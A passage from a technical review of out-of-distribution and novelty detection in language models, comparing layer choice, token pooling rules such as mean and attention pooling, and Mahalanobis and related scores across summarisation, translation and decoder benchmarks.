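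The strong result for depth did not carry over to the larger benchmark either. When Darrin and colleagues reran averaged layers with depth, the AUROC was 74% overall and 75% on English, more than 20 points below the original figure. Their 80% for the Mahalanobis distance was close to the original 81%. The larger benchmark includes tasks with many more classes, and splitting a training set into 77 or 150 classes leaves few reference texts for computing each depth. The two studies also choose the class differently. TRUSTED is good evidence that earlier layers contain useful information, but the size of its advantage seems to depend heavily on the setting.

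### Choosing a layer without anomalies

An oracle layer is the layer that performs best on the OOD test texts, so its score is an upper bound on what choosing one layer could achieve. Nobody running a detector has those texts in advance, so the layer can't be chosen this way in practice. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a study of image classifiers, calls its "Best Hidden Layer" method hypothetical for this reason. Some layers in that study separated in-distribution and OOD images well but ranked them in the wrong order, as mean pooling often did on the Web of Science abstracts.

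Choosing the layer with the highest score also inflates its result. If twelve layers all had a true AUROC of 80%, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, the best layer would appear to reach about 83% on average. The real inflation is usually smaller, because layers tested on the same texts have correlated errors and large test sets reduce those errors. But an oracle layer's lead of two or three points may still be partly luck.

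Labelled examples can be used to choose a layer when the target is known. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search over all 32 layers of a model for the one that best reveals a given behaviour. For each layer, the researchers averaged the token vectors of the training texts and measured how well a simple probe separated the labelled classes on texts held out from its training. They chose the layer with the highest AUROC, taking the earliest if there was a tie. They did not use the evaluation data to choose the layer, so the choice could not bias the final scores. This procedure can be used for novelty detection only with stand-in anomalies, such as texts from another collection. Because the best layer depends on the kind of shift, the layer that suits the stand-ins may be wrong for later anomalies.

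A detector can also weight the layers instead of choosing one. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the layers of a pretrained transformer using calculated importance weights, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the combined vector. The abstract reports better detection with and without fine-tuning, on balanced datasets and on ones where some classes are rare. It mentions no text experiments, so it is not evidence about language models, although the method could be tried on them.

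Results from image models are a poor substitute for results from text models. When Darrin and colleagues repeated their experiment with an image model fine-tuned on a standard set of small pictures, the last layer always did very well and combining layers offered no clear benefit. But *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports useful and complementary signals in the middle layers of image models, especially CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The value of earlier layers seems to depend as much on how a model was trained as on whether it processes text or images.

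### Layers in text-generating models

Recent layer comparisons on decoders mostly concern hallucination, which means detecting false answers rather than unfamiliar ones. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a small classifier on each layer's last-token vectors, using question-answering and summarisation data. The best layer was consistently somewhere in the middle, but its position varied substantially between datasets and models. A rule such as "use layer 16 of 32" would therefore be a reasonable first guess but often not the best choice.

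Wang and colleagues wanted to choose the layer without training a classifier on every one. They tested several existing criteria, including how many directions the vectors effectively fill and how sharply the vectors change direction from one token to the next, but none worked reliably. Their own method uses intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent features are needed to describe the vectors. They calculate it from the ratio of each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which gets closer to 1 as the dimension rises. The second neighbour is typically about 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, and about 1.07 times as far in ten.

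In Wang and colleagues' models, the intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the middle layers and often rises to a higher peak near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and the second reflects surface detail that returns as the model prepares to predict the next word. They choose the first peak, unless the dimension soon climbs steadily past it. Suppose the dimensions in ten layers are 6, 9, 8, 10, 12, 11, 10, 9, 13 and 15, and the method checks the next three layers after each peak. It rejects the 9 in the second layer, because the dimension then rises from 8 to 12. It accepts the 12 in the fifth layer, because the dimension falls over the next three layers, and ignores the 15 at the end.

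Wang and colleagues report that this rule consistently finds the best layer or one close to it. The rule uses no labels, so a novelty detector could apply it to its reference texts alone. It is an open question whether the rule would pick a good layer for novelty detection. If the first peak does favour abstract meaning, that layer might work for detecting new topics but miss changes in style or format.

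Not every score is sensitive to the layer. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) describes a hallucination detector based on the statistical dependence between a model's internal representations. The detector performed nearly the same at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B, with a slight peak near the middle. The difference from the results of Wang and colleagues could come from the score, since a trained classifier is fitted to one particular pattern, while a measure of dependence may reflect something that many layers share. Neither study used distance from a set of ordinary texts, so neither shows how much the layer would matter for a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector on a decoder.

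### Layer and token together

The token position matters in these models too. Wang and colleagues consistently got better detection from the last token of an answer's first sentence than from the last token of the whole answer. They attribute this to noise at the end of generated text, where models may repeat themselves or drift off the subject. For novelty detection, that repetition or drift could be the anomaly. Also, a token's embedding in a causal decoder reflects only the text up to that token, so a detector that reads only the end of the first sentence would miss any later error, such as a wrong dose in the fifth sentence.

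Orgad and colleagues (2025, cited by Wang and colleagues) came closest to studying a localized signal. They probed every fifth layer of a decoder at several token positions and got the best results at the token containing the exact answer, generally in the middle layers. This supports the idea that evidence of an error can remain concentrated in one place, but the probes were trained on labelled right and wrong answers, and finding the answer token required either the correct answer or a second model. Chen and colleagues varied both the layers and the token pooling in their word-replacement probes, but also trained them on labelled examples. None of these studies varies the layer and the token pooling rule together in a novelty detector for localized anomalies.

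The choice of layer probably interacts with the choice of pooling. A misspelt word or a stray word in another language is odd in itself, so it should stand out in early layers, before attention has mixed its vector with those of its neighbours. A wrong dose can look odd only in a layer where the number's vector already reflects the name of the drug, so no single layer is likely to be best for both kinds of anomaly.

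One cautious option is to score every token in every layer and keep the highest score. The earlier calculation for five odd tokens in a 500-token text gives a rough estimate of how much detection this loses. With 32 layers there are 16,000 scores instead of 500, so the threshold for 5% false alarms rises from 3.7σ to 4.5σ if all the scores are independent. If the five tokens score 4σ too high in only one layer, the detection rate falls from 99% when the right layer is known to about 85% when it isn't. That loss is modest, and correlation between layers would make it smaller. However, the calculation assumes that the scores from all layers are on the same scale and that ordinary texts contain no rare names or odd strings of digits. In practice, taking a maximum can work badly, as when Darrin and colleagues got 75% from the highest Mahalanobis score over layers, against 92% from the last layer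 alone.

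## Learned pooling in summarisation, translation and language models

The pooling rules compared so far do not depend on the reference texts. A detector could instead learn from ordinary texts how to weight tokens. AP-OOD, an attention pooling method, does this for models that summarise, translate or continue text. Hofmann and colleagues designed it as an alternative to a detector that averages token vectors, so their experiments give some idea of what learned weights add over plain averaging.

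### Averaging what a model reads and what it writes

Many summarisation and translation models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) averaged the last-layer token vectors of each to get one vector for the input and another for the output. They fitted one Mahalanobis detector to the training inputs and a second to their reference outputs.

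The summarisation tests used a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The OOD texts were whole documents from other sources, so the tests measure diffuse shifts. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for four of the five OOD collections. The next two subsections explain perplexity, the relative distance and the linear classifier.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
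|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Linear classifier, input | 99.7 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Averaged input embeddings are enough to detect Reddit stories and dialogues as novel, but not news from other publishers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, averaged output embeddings work far better. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the reference summaries. When a model writes "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary, every output token is out of place, so averaging over the tokens doesn't weaken the signal.

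*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) provides separate evidence that an average represents generated text well. It compared vectors from language models with vectors that an image model produced for matching pictures. Averages over the generated tokens agreed with the image vectors better than any single token did, and the agreement improved as more tokens were averaged. However, this tested overall meaning, so a wrong number in the text would hardly affect the result.

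### Distance relative to general text

The relative Mahalanobis distance asks whether a text is further from the reference texts than from text in general. It subtracts one squared distance from another:

$$\text{RMD}(z)=\text{MD}_{\text{ref}}(z)-\text{MD}_{\text{background}}(z)$$

Ren and colleagues fitted the background distribution to web pages from C4 for summarisation and to translated web text from ParaCrawl for translation. A negative result means the text is relatively close to the reference texts.

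Suppose the reference vectors centre on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions, and the background centres on (0, 4) with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the reference centre. The first has a squared distance of 10 from the background, so its relative distance is −1. The second has a squared distance of 0.06 from the background, so its relative distance is 8.94. The method discounts the first vector because it is about as unusual for web text as for the reference collection. The second scores high because it is unusual for the reference collection but ordinary for web text.

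If both distributions are normal with the same covariance, the squared terms cancel and the relative distance becomes a weighted sum of the vector's dimensions, as in a logistic regression classifier. Ren and colleagues also trained such a classifier to tell reference vectors from background vectors, and its results are in the last row of the table.

For the outputs, they fitted the background to text the model had generated from web pages. This requires no reference summaries, and the background then includes the typical defects of summaries written for unfamiliar inputs.

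A background collection gives the detector a direction in which to look for anomalies, which reference texts alone can't provide. Here the direction runs from BBC news towards the general web. As the earlier arithmetic showed, when the direction of an anomaly is unknown, most of its effect disappears among hundreds of irrelevant dimensions. The background's direction helps detect an article from another publisher, but not a wrong dose in a medical answer, because the error doesn't make the answer more like a web page.

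### Why perplexity does poorly on summaries

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by its own output. Its logarithm is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the output token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of output tokens. It requires no reference vectors, but it does involve pooling, because it averages one score per token. A single surprising token in a long output therefore has little effect on it.

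On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity has an AUROC of 42.4%, so the model's summaries of these unfamiliar articles tend to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC ones. One reason may be that useless outputs can be very predictable. If a model gives each token of a stock phrase a probability of 0.9, the log-perplexity is 0.11. If it gives each token of a good summary a probability of 0.3, because several wordings would do, the log-perplexity is 1.20, about eleven times as high.

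Hofmann and colleagues similarly argue that a model's uncertainty is better evidence of an unfamiliar input in translation than in summarisation. An article has many acceptable summaries, more than a sentence has acceptable translations, so a summariser spreads its probability over several continuations even when the input is familiar.

More elaborate scores based on output probabilities didn't solve the problem for summaries. Ren and colleagues ran the model ten times with parts of it randomly switched off and averaged the perplexities. This raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles to only 49.7% and took ten times as much computation as a single run.

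Perplexity predicts summary quality better when the articles are familiar. Ren and colleagues paid people to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections. The rank correlation between low perplexity and a high rating was 0.26 within XSum and 0.07 within the chat dialogues. For the relative distance of the output, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.31. With all four collections merged, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity alone, 0.39 for distance alone, and 0.42 for the sum of their percentile ranks.

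The 0.05 means that, among summaries of BBC articles, the novelty score of the averaged output was almost useless for identifying the ones people thought were bad. This suggests that the score is poorly suited to catching errors in otherwise normal text. A separate model that checked whether each summary followed from its article reached 0.34.

### Splitting the distance into directions

To introduce learned weights, Hofmann and colleagues first rewrite the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions:

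$$d^2=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(w_j^\top\bar z-w_j^\top\mu\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the averaged vector, $\mu$ is the centre of the reference vectors, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Each $w_j$ is a direction, scaled so that directions with little ordinary variation count more. In the earlier example, with a centre of (1, 1) and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the directions are (2, 0) and (0, 1). For the vector (2.5, 1), the first direction contributes (5 − 2)² = 9 and the second contributes 0. The total is 9, the square of the distance of 3 found earlier.

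AP-OOD then gives each direction its own pooled vector. It uses $w_j$ twice, as the direction in which to measure the deviation and as the attention query that weights the tokens. If $Z$ contains the token vectors of one text and $\tilde Z$ contains those of all the reference texts, the squared distance becomes

$$d^2=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^\top Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j)-w_j^\top\tilde Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\tilde Z^\top w_j)\right)^2$$

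Each of the $M$ terms is a head, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of its attention weights. A head can have several queries, and the softmax then weights every token-query pair.

Training needs only ordinary texts. The loss for each head is its average squared deviation on those texts, minus the logarithm of its squared length:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_j^2(Z_i,\tilde Z)-\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

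The first part favours queries whose pooled value varies little between ordinary texts. Without the second part, training could eliminate the deviation by shrinking the query to zero. The language model doesn't change during training.

The toy example of two-token texts with equal averages shows how this can work. Training on the normal texts alone places a single query near one of the two normal tokens, say (1, 1). In a normal text, the token at (1, 1) gets nearly all the weight, so the pooled vector is close to (1, 1). In an anomalous text, the tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the query and get half the weight each, so the pooled vector is close to (0, 0). The detector can tell the two texts apart because the dot product of the pooled vector with the query is about 2 for the normal text and about 0 for the anomalous one.

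The query in this example matches a normal token rather than the odd ones, and the anomalous text stands out because it lacks that token. A long text with one wrong number would still contain plenty of normal tokens for such a query to match.

The toy version also weights tokens by their Euclidean distance from the query instead of their dot product with it, because distance works better in two dimensions. On summarisation inputs, the Euclidean version reached an average AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 99.0% for the dot product.

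### Results on three kinds of model

Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on 100,000 reference texts and compared it with detectors that use averaged vectors, including Deep SVDD, which learns a transformation that packs ordinary texts into a small sphere and scores a new text by its distance from the centre. The summarisation tests used PEGASUS and the four OOD collections in the table above. The translation tests used an English-to-French model and eight collections, including legal texts, subtitles and the Koran. Each entry gives the average AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent.

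| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, input | 88.44 / 39.69 | 80.38 / 60.56 | 91.60 / 27.84 | | 98.91 / 4.67 |
| Summarisation, output | 86.04 / 41.51 | 88.49 / 38.98 | 88.31 / 32.33 | 63.75 / 63.21 | 96.39 / 16.26 |
| Translation, input | 70.96 / 80.49 | 71.00 / 80.27 | 69.72 / 83.12 | | 74.81 / 75.25 |
| Translation, output | 71.46 / 84.28 | 74.39 / 81.10 | 69.22 / 85.74 | 72.25 / 77.08 | 77.38 / 70.37 |
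| Pythia-160M | 67.81 / 76.09 | 65.28 / 89.62 | 69.34 / 89.93 | 77.59 / 59.25 | 86.67 / 55.81 |

The largest improvement is on summarisation inputs, and nearly all of it comes from news. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the FPR95 is 92.16% with the Mahalanobis distance, 74.20% with Deep SVDD and 12.88% with AP-OOD. The Mahalanobis distance already had an FPR95 of 2.43% on Reddit stories and 0.17% on dialogues. The conference abstract by Hofmann and colleagues gives slightly different headline figures, with the FPR95 falling from 27.77% to 5.91% in summarisation and from 75.19% to 68.13% in translation.

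The improvement on summarisation outputs is harder to judge because the two papers report different results for the baseline. In Ren and colleagues' results, their output Mahalanobis detector has an average AUROC of 96.2% over the same four collections, almost the same as AP-OOD's 96.4%. Hofmann and colleagues measured only 86.0% for that detector. On inputs, the two papers give similar figures (85.5% and 88.4%). One possible cause of the gap on outputs, which neither paper confirms, is the choice of summaries used to fit the detector. Ren and colleagues used the reference summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues' description suggests that they used summaries generated by the model.

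In translation, AP-OOD lowers the FPR95 on outputs to 70.37%, from 77.08% for perplexity, a baseline that does not pool vectors. About seven in ten OOD texts still pass as normal. Perplexity's results differ widely between the two papers. Over the same eight collections, its average AUROC is 46% in Ren and colleagues' results and 72% in Hofmann and colleagues'. For texts about information technology, it is 34% and 91%. The two groups trained their own models, one for two million steps and the other for 100,000, so the usefulness of perplexity may depend heavily on the model.

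Some of the misses in translation may be harmless. Ren and colleagues found that none of their methods recognised the legal texts as OOD. Those texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test collection did, and the model translated them better than its own held-out data.

Pythia-160M is a small causal decoder trained on the Pile, a broad mixture of text. On this model, AP-OOD improves the average AUROC by almost 19 points over the Mahalanobis distance, but its FPR95 is only 3.4 points lower than that of perplexity. On posts from the forum 4chan, AP-OOD's AUROC is 87.97%, but its FPR95 is 88.34%. Most of the posts score higher than most Pile texts, but a threshold that flags 5% of Pile texts would catch only about 12% of the posts. The comparison didn't include last-token pooling.

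AP-OOD takes little time compared with generating text. For 32 inputs of 512 tokens, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance, 28 milliseconds for the encoder and about 35 seconds for generation. Checking the input before generating can therefore save much computation when the detector rejects a text.

### Setting the sharpness to zero

The comparison between AP-OOD and the other detectors changes the pooling, the distance and the training all at once. Hofmann and colleagues' test of different values of $\beta$ is a cleaner comparison, because it keeps the rest of the method the same. Setting $\beta=0$ gives mean pooling. These are averages over the four summarisation collections, again with AUROC first and FPR95 second:

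| Sharpness β | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.11 / 58.64 | 84.65 / 59.52 |
| 0.03 | 94.79 / 25.42 | 81.08 / 53.87 |
| 0.25 | 98.96 / 3.96 | 94.10 / 33.68 |
| 0.5 | 98.74 / 5.91 | 95.59 / 16.55 |
| 1 | 97.43 / 10.94 | 95.11 / 18.55 |
| 2 | 95.28 / 18.16 | 95.19 / 18.34 |

Moving from equal weights to $\beta=0.25$ raises the input AUROC by almost 15 points, far more than the differences between fixed pooling rules in earlier benchmarks and much more than the variation between the five training runs.

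However, the row for $\beta=0$ is a poor stand-in for ordinary mean pooling. Its input AUROC is 84.11%, compared with 88.44% for the standard Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues prove that AP-OOD reduces to a Mahalanobis distance with mean pooling when $\beta=0$, but the proof requires as many heads as dimensions and assumes that all texts have the same length. When lengths differ, longer texts count more towards the centre. In the input test, the model had 1,024 dimensions but apparently only 256 heads, with four queries each. At $\beta=0$, the four queries in a head act only through their average, so the detector measures at most 256 directions.

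Even 1,024 heads might not reproduce the standard distance. The proof shows that any set of independent directions defines some Mahalanobis distance, but not that training will find the one that matches the covariance of the reference texts. At $\beta=0$, a head with one query minimises its loss by pointing in the direction where averaged vectors vary least, and that direction is the same for every head. Hofmann and colleagues found that a head ended up identical whether they trained it alone or with a second one, so heads train independently and nothing pushes them to cover different directions. With a larger $\beta$, the loss can have several minima, as in the toy example, and heads that start in different places can settle in different minima. This explanation follows from the loss function, but no experiment has isolated it.

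A fairer comparison is with Deep SVDD, the best detector that uses averaged inputs, which has an AUROC of 91.60%. Attention adds about seven points to that and still lowers FPR95 by a large amount.

The best sharpness $\beta$ depends on the data. Hofmann and colleagues describe the method as relatively insensitive to values between 0.25 and 2, which is fair for the average AUROC. But on CNN and Daily Mail inputs, the FPR95 rises from 11% at 0.25 to 63% at 2, while on outputs, 0.25 is the worst value in that range. They chose $\beta$ and the numbers of heads and queries by testing how well each setting detected texts from C4, so even the "unsupervised" detector, which learned its queries from ordinary texts alone, depended on outliers for its settings. Someone without suitable outliers would have to guess these settings and might get a noticeably worse detector.

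How the queries are divided among heads also matters. With 1,024 queries in total, the input FPR95 was 3.61% for 512 heads with two queries each and 30.39% for a single head with all 1,024. Separate deviations can add up across many heads, whereas a single head has to compress the text into one number. Hofmann and colleagues also found that models with few heads and many queries per head tend to overfit when there are only about 10,000 reference texts.

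### What averaging had kept

The summarisation results suggest that averaging can preserve the evidence, unlike the toy example, in which averaging removes it and attention recovers it. Ren and colleagues' linear classifier uses averaged input vectors and separates CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 99.7%. Hofmann and colleagues got 99.5% with the same kind of classifier. It learns from C4 web pages, not from the test collection, although a web crawl may contain similar news articles. The averaged vectors must therefore still differ clearly between the publishers, but the Mahalanobis distance makes poor use of that difference, with an AUROC of 65% to 69%.

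One reason may be that the Mahalanobis distance measures from a single centre. *Rainproof* (2022) presents this as the distance's main drawback for text generation. A text generator has no classes to supply separate centres, yet plots of a translation model's encoder vectors show several clusters. The k-nearest-neighbour score has no centre, and with normalised vectors it raised Ren and colleagues' AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail inputs from 65.1% to 88.7%. But it did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on the other three collections in the table, and Hofmann and colleagues found it worse on all four, so multiple clusters can't be the whole explanation.

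Attention pooling may succeed because it also responds to how the tokens vary within a text. Take the projections of a text's tokens on a query $w$, meaning the dot products $w^\top z_i$. For small values of $\beta$, the pooled value is approximately

$$\text{mean of the projections}+\beta\times\text{variance of the projections}$$

In the toy example, the projections on (1, 1) are 2 and −2 in a normal text and 0 and 0 in an anomalous one. The means are equal, but the variances are 4 and 0. Two news collections could differ in the same way, with similar averages but different spreads of vocabulary. Hara and colleagues have studied how averages hide such differences. If the improvement comes from capturing differences in spread, a detector that combined the mean and variance of the token vectors might achieve much of it without learned queries. Hofmann and colleagues didn't include such a detector.

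Pooling matters less in summarisation when training includes outlier examples. AP-OOD trained on 10,000 C4 texts has an average FPR95 of 0.11% on inputs, against 0.97% for the linear classifier on averaged embeddings. A difference remains in translation, where AP-OOD has an AUROC of 88.31% and the linear classifier has 84.74% with 100,000 outlier texts.

### Would attention pick out one odd token?

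Suppose a text has 500 tokens, and 499 of them have a projection of 0 on the head's query. The table gives the head's pooled value, calculated from its formula, for different projections of the remaining token.

| Sharpness β | Odd token at +4 | Odd token at +8 | Odd token at −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.016 | −0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.117 | −0.002 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 6.85 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.43 | 8.00 | 0.00 |

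A sharp enough attention head behaves like a maximum along one direction, so a single token can determine its value. This largely avoids the dilution that affects an average. But the head then ignores a token that is equally unusual in the opposite direction, which only a head with an opposing query could detect. Scoring each token separately doesn't have this problem. The sharpness needed for one token to dominate also depends on the length of the query vector, which the model learns in training.

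Training selects queries whose pooled values are stable across ordinary texts, and nothing in it directs the heads towards future anomalies. A stable value makes any change easier to notice, so a head could be very good at detecting a particular odd token, but only if that token happens to have a high projection on the head's query. If rare names in ordinary texts also have high projections on that query, the pooled value won't be stable, and training will tend not to select the query.

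A single responsive head would also have to stand out from the rest, because the final score sums the squared deviations of all the heads, including the ordinary variation in the other 255. When Hofmann and colleagues used only the most deviant head, the average AUROC fell from 98.74% to 97.74% on inputs and from 95.59% to 92.05% on outputs. In these tests, then, the evidence was spread over many heads, as would be expected when whole documents come from another source. Using only the most deviant head might work better when the anomaly is in one token.

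Hofmann and colleagues examined which tokens the heads weighted most heavily in one randomly chosen generated output from each of the four summarisation collections. They looked at the two heads with the largest deviations, one in each direction. The patterns differed between heads, and the researchers found it hard to trace an output's novelty to a single token or a small group. Four texts are a small sample, and because each was generated from a wholly unfamiliar input, the novelty may not have been concentrated in a few tokens.

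Ren and colleagues had more success with sentences. They removed one sentence at a time from an input article, recomputed the novelty score, and used the resulting drop as that sentence's score. In their published example, a Newsroom article with tweets mixed into the text, the tweets scored positive and the main text negative. The averaged vector had therefore kept enough information to locate the tweets, although a tweet full of emojis is much easier to locate than a wrong dose in an otherwise correct sentence.

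## Tests where only a few tokens carry the signal

The published evidence on anomalies as small as a wrong dose is incomplete. Some unsupervised detectors pool words or tokens later, which should help, but their developers tested them on whole documents about the wrong subject. Some supervised studies use texts that differ in only a few words, but their classifiers learn from labelled examples of that difference.

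### Attention heads over separate words

*Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text* (Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2019) introduced CVDD (Context Vector Data Description), an early detector that learns its pooling weights from ordinary texts. The main experiments used GloVe and fastText, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. No attention layer mixes the word vectors before pooling, so an odd word can influence the pooled vector only through its own weight. This makes the effect of a pooling rule easier to isolate than in a language model. Ruff and colleagues also tried BERT vectors but saw no improvement that would justify the extra computation.

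Each attention head in CVDD assigns weights to the words and computes a weighted average, $m_k$. Each head also has a context vector, $c_k$, which represents one theme of the ordinary texts. With $r$ heads, the novelty score is the average cosine distance between the two:

$$s=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{1-\cos(c_k,m_k)}{2}$$

Training adjusts the heads and context vectors together to make this distance small for ordinary texts. A penalty pushes the context vectors to be orthogonal, so that they represent different themes.

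A head can make the distance small by putting most of its weight on words typical of the collection. For Reuters items about shipping, the highest-weighted words in the best context included "port", "ships" and "seamen". A shipping report with one strange sentence would still contain plenty of such words for the heads to match, as with the heads in AP-OOD.

Suppose a context vector is (1, 0), and a text has 49 words at (1, 0) and one odd word at (0, 1). With equal weights, the pooled vector is (0.98, 0.02) and its distance from the context vector is 0.0001. A text containing only odd words has a distance of 0.5. Scored alone, the single odd word would also have a distance of 0.5, but CVDD computes the distance only after pooling, and its training tends to lower the odd word's weight.

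Ruff and colleagues removed numbers, punctuation, common function words and all words shorter than three letters. In the running example of a wrong dose, this would delete "500 mg" before pooling.

They compared CVDD with one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around the reference vectors. The support vector machines received each document as a single vector, pooled by a plain mean, an element-wise maximum, or a mean weighted by tf-idf, which favours words that occur in few documents. In each test, one subject class counted as normal and documents from all the other classes counted as anomalous. The table averages the published AUROCs, in per cent, over seven Reuters classes and six groups of newsgroups.

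| Documents and word vectors | Mean | tf-idf mean | Element-wise max | CVDD, 3 heads | CVDD, 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, GloVe | 93.3 | 88.6 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
| Reuters, fastText | 90.4 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, GloVe | 71.4 | 73.1 | 58.5 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups, fastText | 69.7 | 71.6 | 62.0 | 69.7 | 63.1 |

For diffuse shifts, element-wise max pooling did worse than the mean in all 26 combinations of class and word vectors, by 9.5 points on average. One possible reason is that longer documents tend to have higher maxima whatever their subject, which adds variation unrelated to novelty.

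Learned attention had no such consistent advantage. With ten heads, it beat the plain mean slightly on Reuters but lost to it by 7 to 9 points on the newsgroups. The comparison favours the support vector machines a little, because Ruff and colleagues reported the best result from four settings for them but the average over settings for CVDD.

The tf-idf weights helped on the newsgroups and hurt on Reuters. Ruff and colleagues suggest that on the larger newsgroup collection, the weights filter out general language that gives little information about the subject. Weighting by rarity would also give an out-of-place word more influence if the word is rare, but not if it is common.

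CVDD also dilutes evidence when it averages its heads. On the newsgroups with fastText vectors, the average over three heads reached 69.7%, but the best single context for each class reached 82.3%. For the recreation groups, the figures were 60.6% and 85.1%. Ruff and colleagues picked those contexts using the test labels, so the higher figures overstate what a working detector could achieve, as oracle-layer figures do. They propose that a user who knows which theme matters could weight the heads accordingly.

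In a separate demonstration, they trained ten heads on 25,000 film reviews and looked at the test reviews with the highest scores. The top one repeated the same phrase many times. That anomaly doesn't depend on subject, but the repetition runs through the review, so the signal isn't confined to a few tokens.

### Token scores that end in an average

*DATE* (2021) comes closer to the problem with a detector that learns to recognise individual wrong tokens. It adapts ELECTRA, a method for training language models. A generator replaces some tokens in an ordinary text, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the replaced tokens from the originals. DATE also trains the discriminator to identify which of several preset patterns of positions the generator altered.

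The training data therefore contain many localized anomalies, created without labels. A discriminator trained this way on medical answers might learn that "500" rarely follows the name of a certain drug, even though "500" is common elsewhere. A distance between vectors is not trained on comparable examples.

At test time, DATE gives the unaltered text to the discriminator and averages the probabilities that each token is original. A low average indicates an anomaly. Suppose the discriminator reads a 200-token text and gives 197 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.98 and three wrong ones a probability of 0.10. The average is 0.967, compared with 0.98 if the three tokens were also ordinary. A harmless text in a slightly unusual style, with 0.965 for every token, would rank as more anomalous than the text with three errors. Using the lowest probability instead of the average would reverse that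 ranking, but it might also flag every rare name.

On 20 Newsgroups, in the same setup as the CVDD experiments, DATE reportedly beat the best CVDD result by 13.5% and the best one-class support vector machine by 11.7%, using the same settings for every class. The anomalies are again documents on other subjects, so nearly every part of the text can lower the average token score. The comparison also changes the language model, the training task, and the order of scoring and pooling, so the improvement can't be credited to token scores alone.

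The later benchmark by Xiao and Fan doesn't separate these factors either. They combined ten general detectors with each of 33 embeddings, but they could include DATE only as a complete method because it works on raw text. FATE keeps the highest-scoring parts of a text, which suits a small anomaly better than averaging everything, but it learns from a few labelled anomalies.

### Passages that differ in their marker words

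Supervised studies offer better control over where the signal lies. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared 19 pooling rules on three decoders, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. It covered 17 concepts, from academic tone to toxicity. For each concept, a linear classifier learned to separate about 700 passages that have it from 700 that don't. Every rule used the same training method and, within each model, the same layer, which Agarwal chose from the results of plain mean pooling.

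For ten concepts, the two groups consist of different texts, often from different sources. For example, the academic-tone passages are abstracts of scientific papers, and the contrasting passages are Reddit posts. These are diffuse shifts, like those that earlier benchmarks tested.

The other seven concepts (causation, contrast, conditionality, hedging, negation, legal language and frustration) use two versions of the same passage. In one version, a set of rules has removed or replaced only the words that express the concept. For causation, the rules delete explicit connectives, such as "because". The passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, and paired versions differ in length by at most 25 tokens. Both versions have the same subject, author and format, so a classifier can succeed only by using the altered words or their effects on other tokens.

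This design resembles a localized anomaly more closely than whole-document replacement does, but not exactly. A passage can contain several marker words spread over its full length, and the rewriting removes them all. A text with a dozen hedges therefore gives a pooling rule more signal than a text with one wrong number.

Over all 17 concepts and three models, the leading rules have very similar AUROCs:

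| Pooling rule | AUROC (%) | Average rank among the 19 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean (average of four section averages) | 78.0 | 4.70 |
| Mean of all tokens | 77.0 | 6.97 |
| Mean of content words | 76.8 | 6.85 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 76.6 | 12.30 |
| Last token | 76.4 | 13.12 |
| Element-wise max | 74.8 | 11.64 |
| First token | 50.2 | 13.00 |

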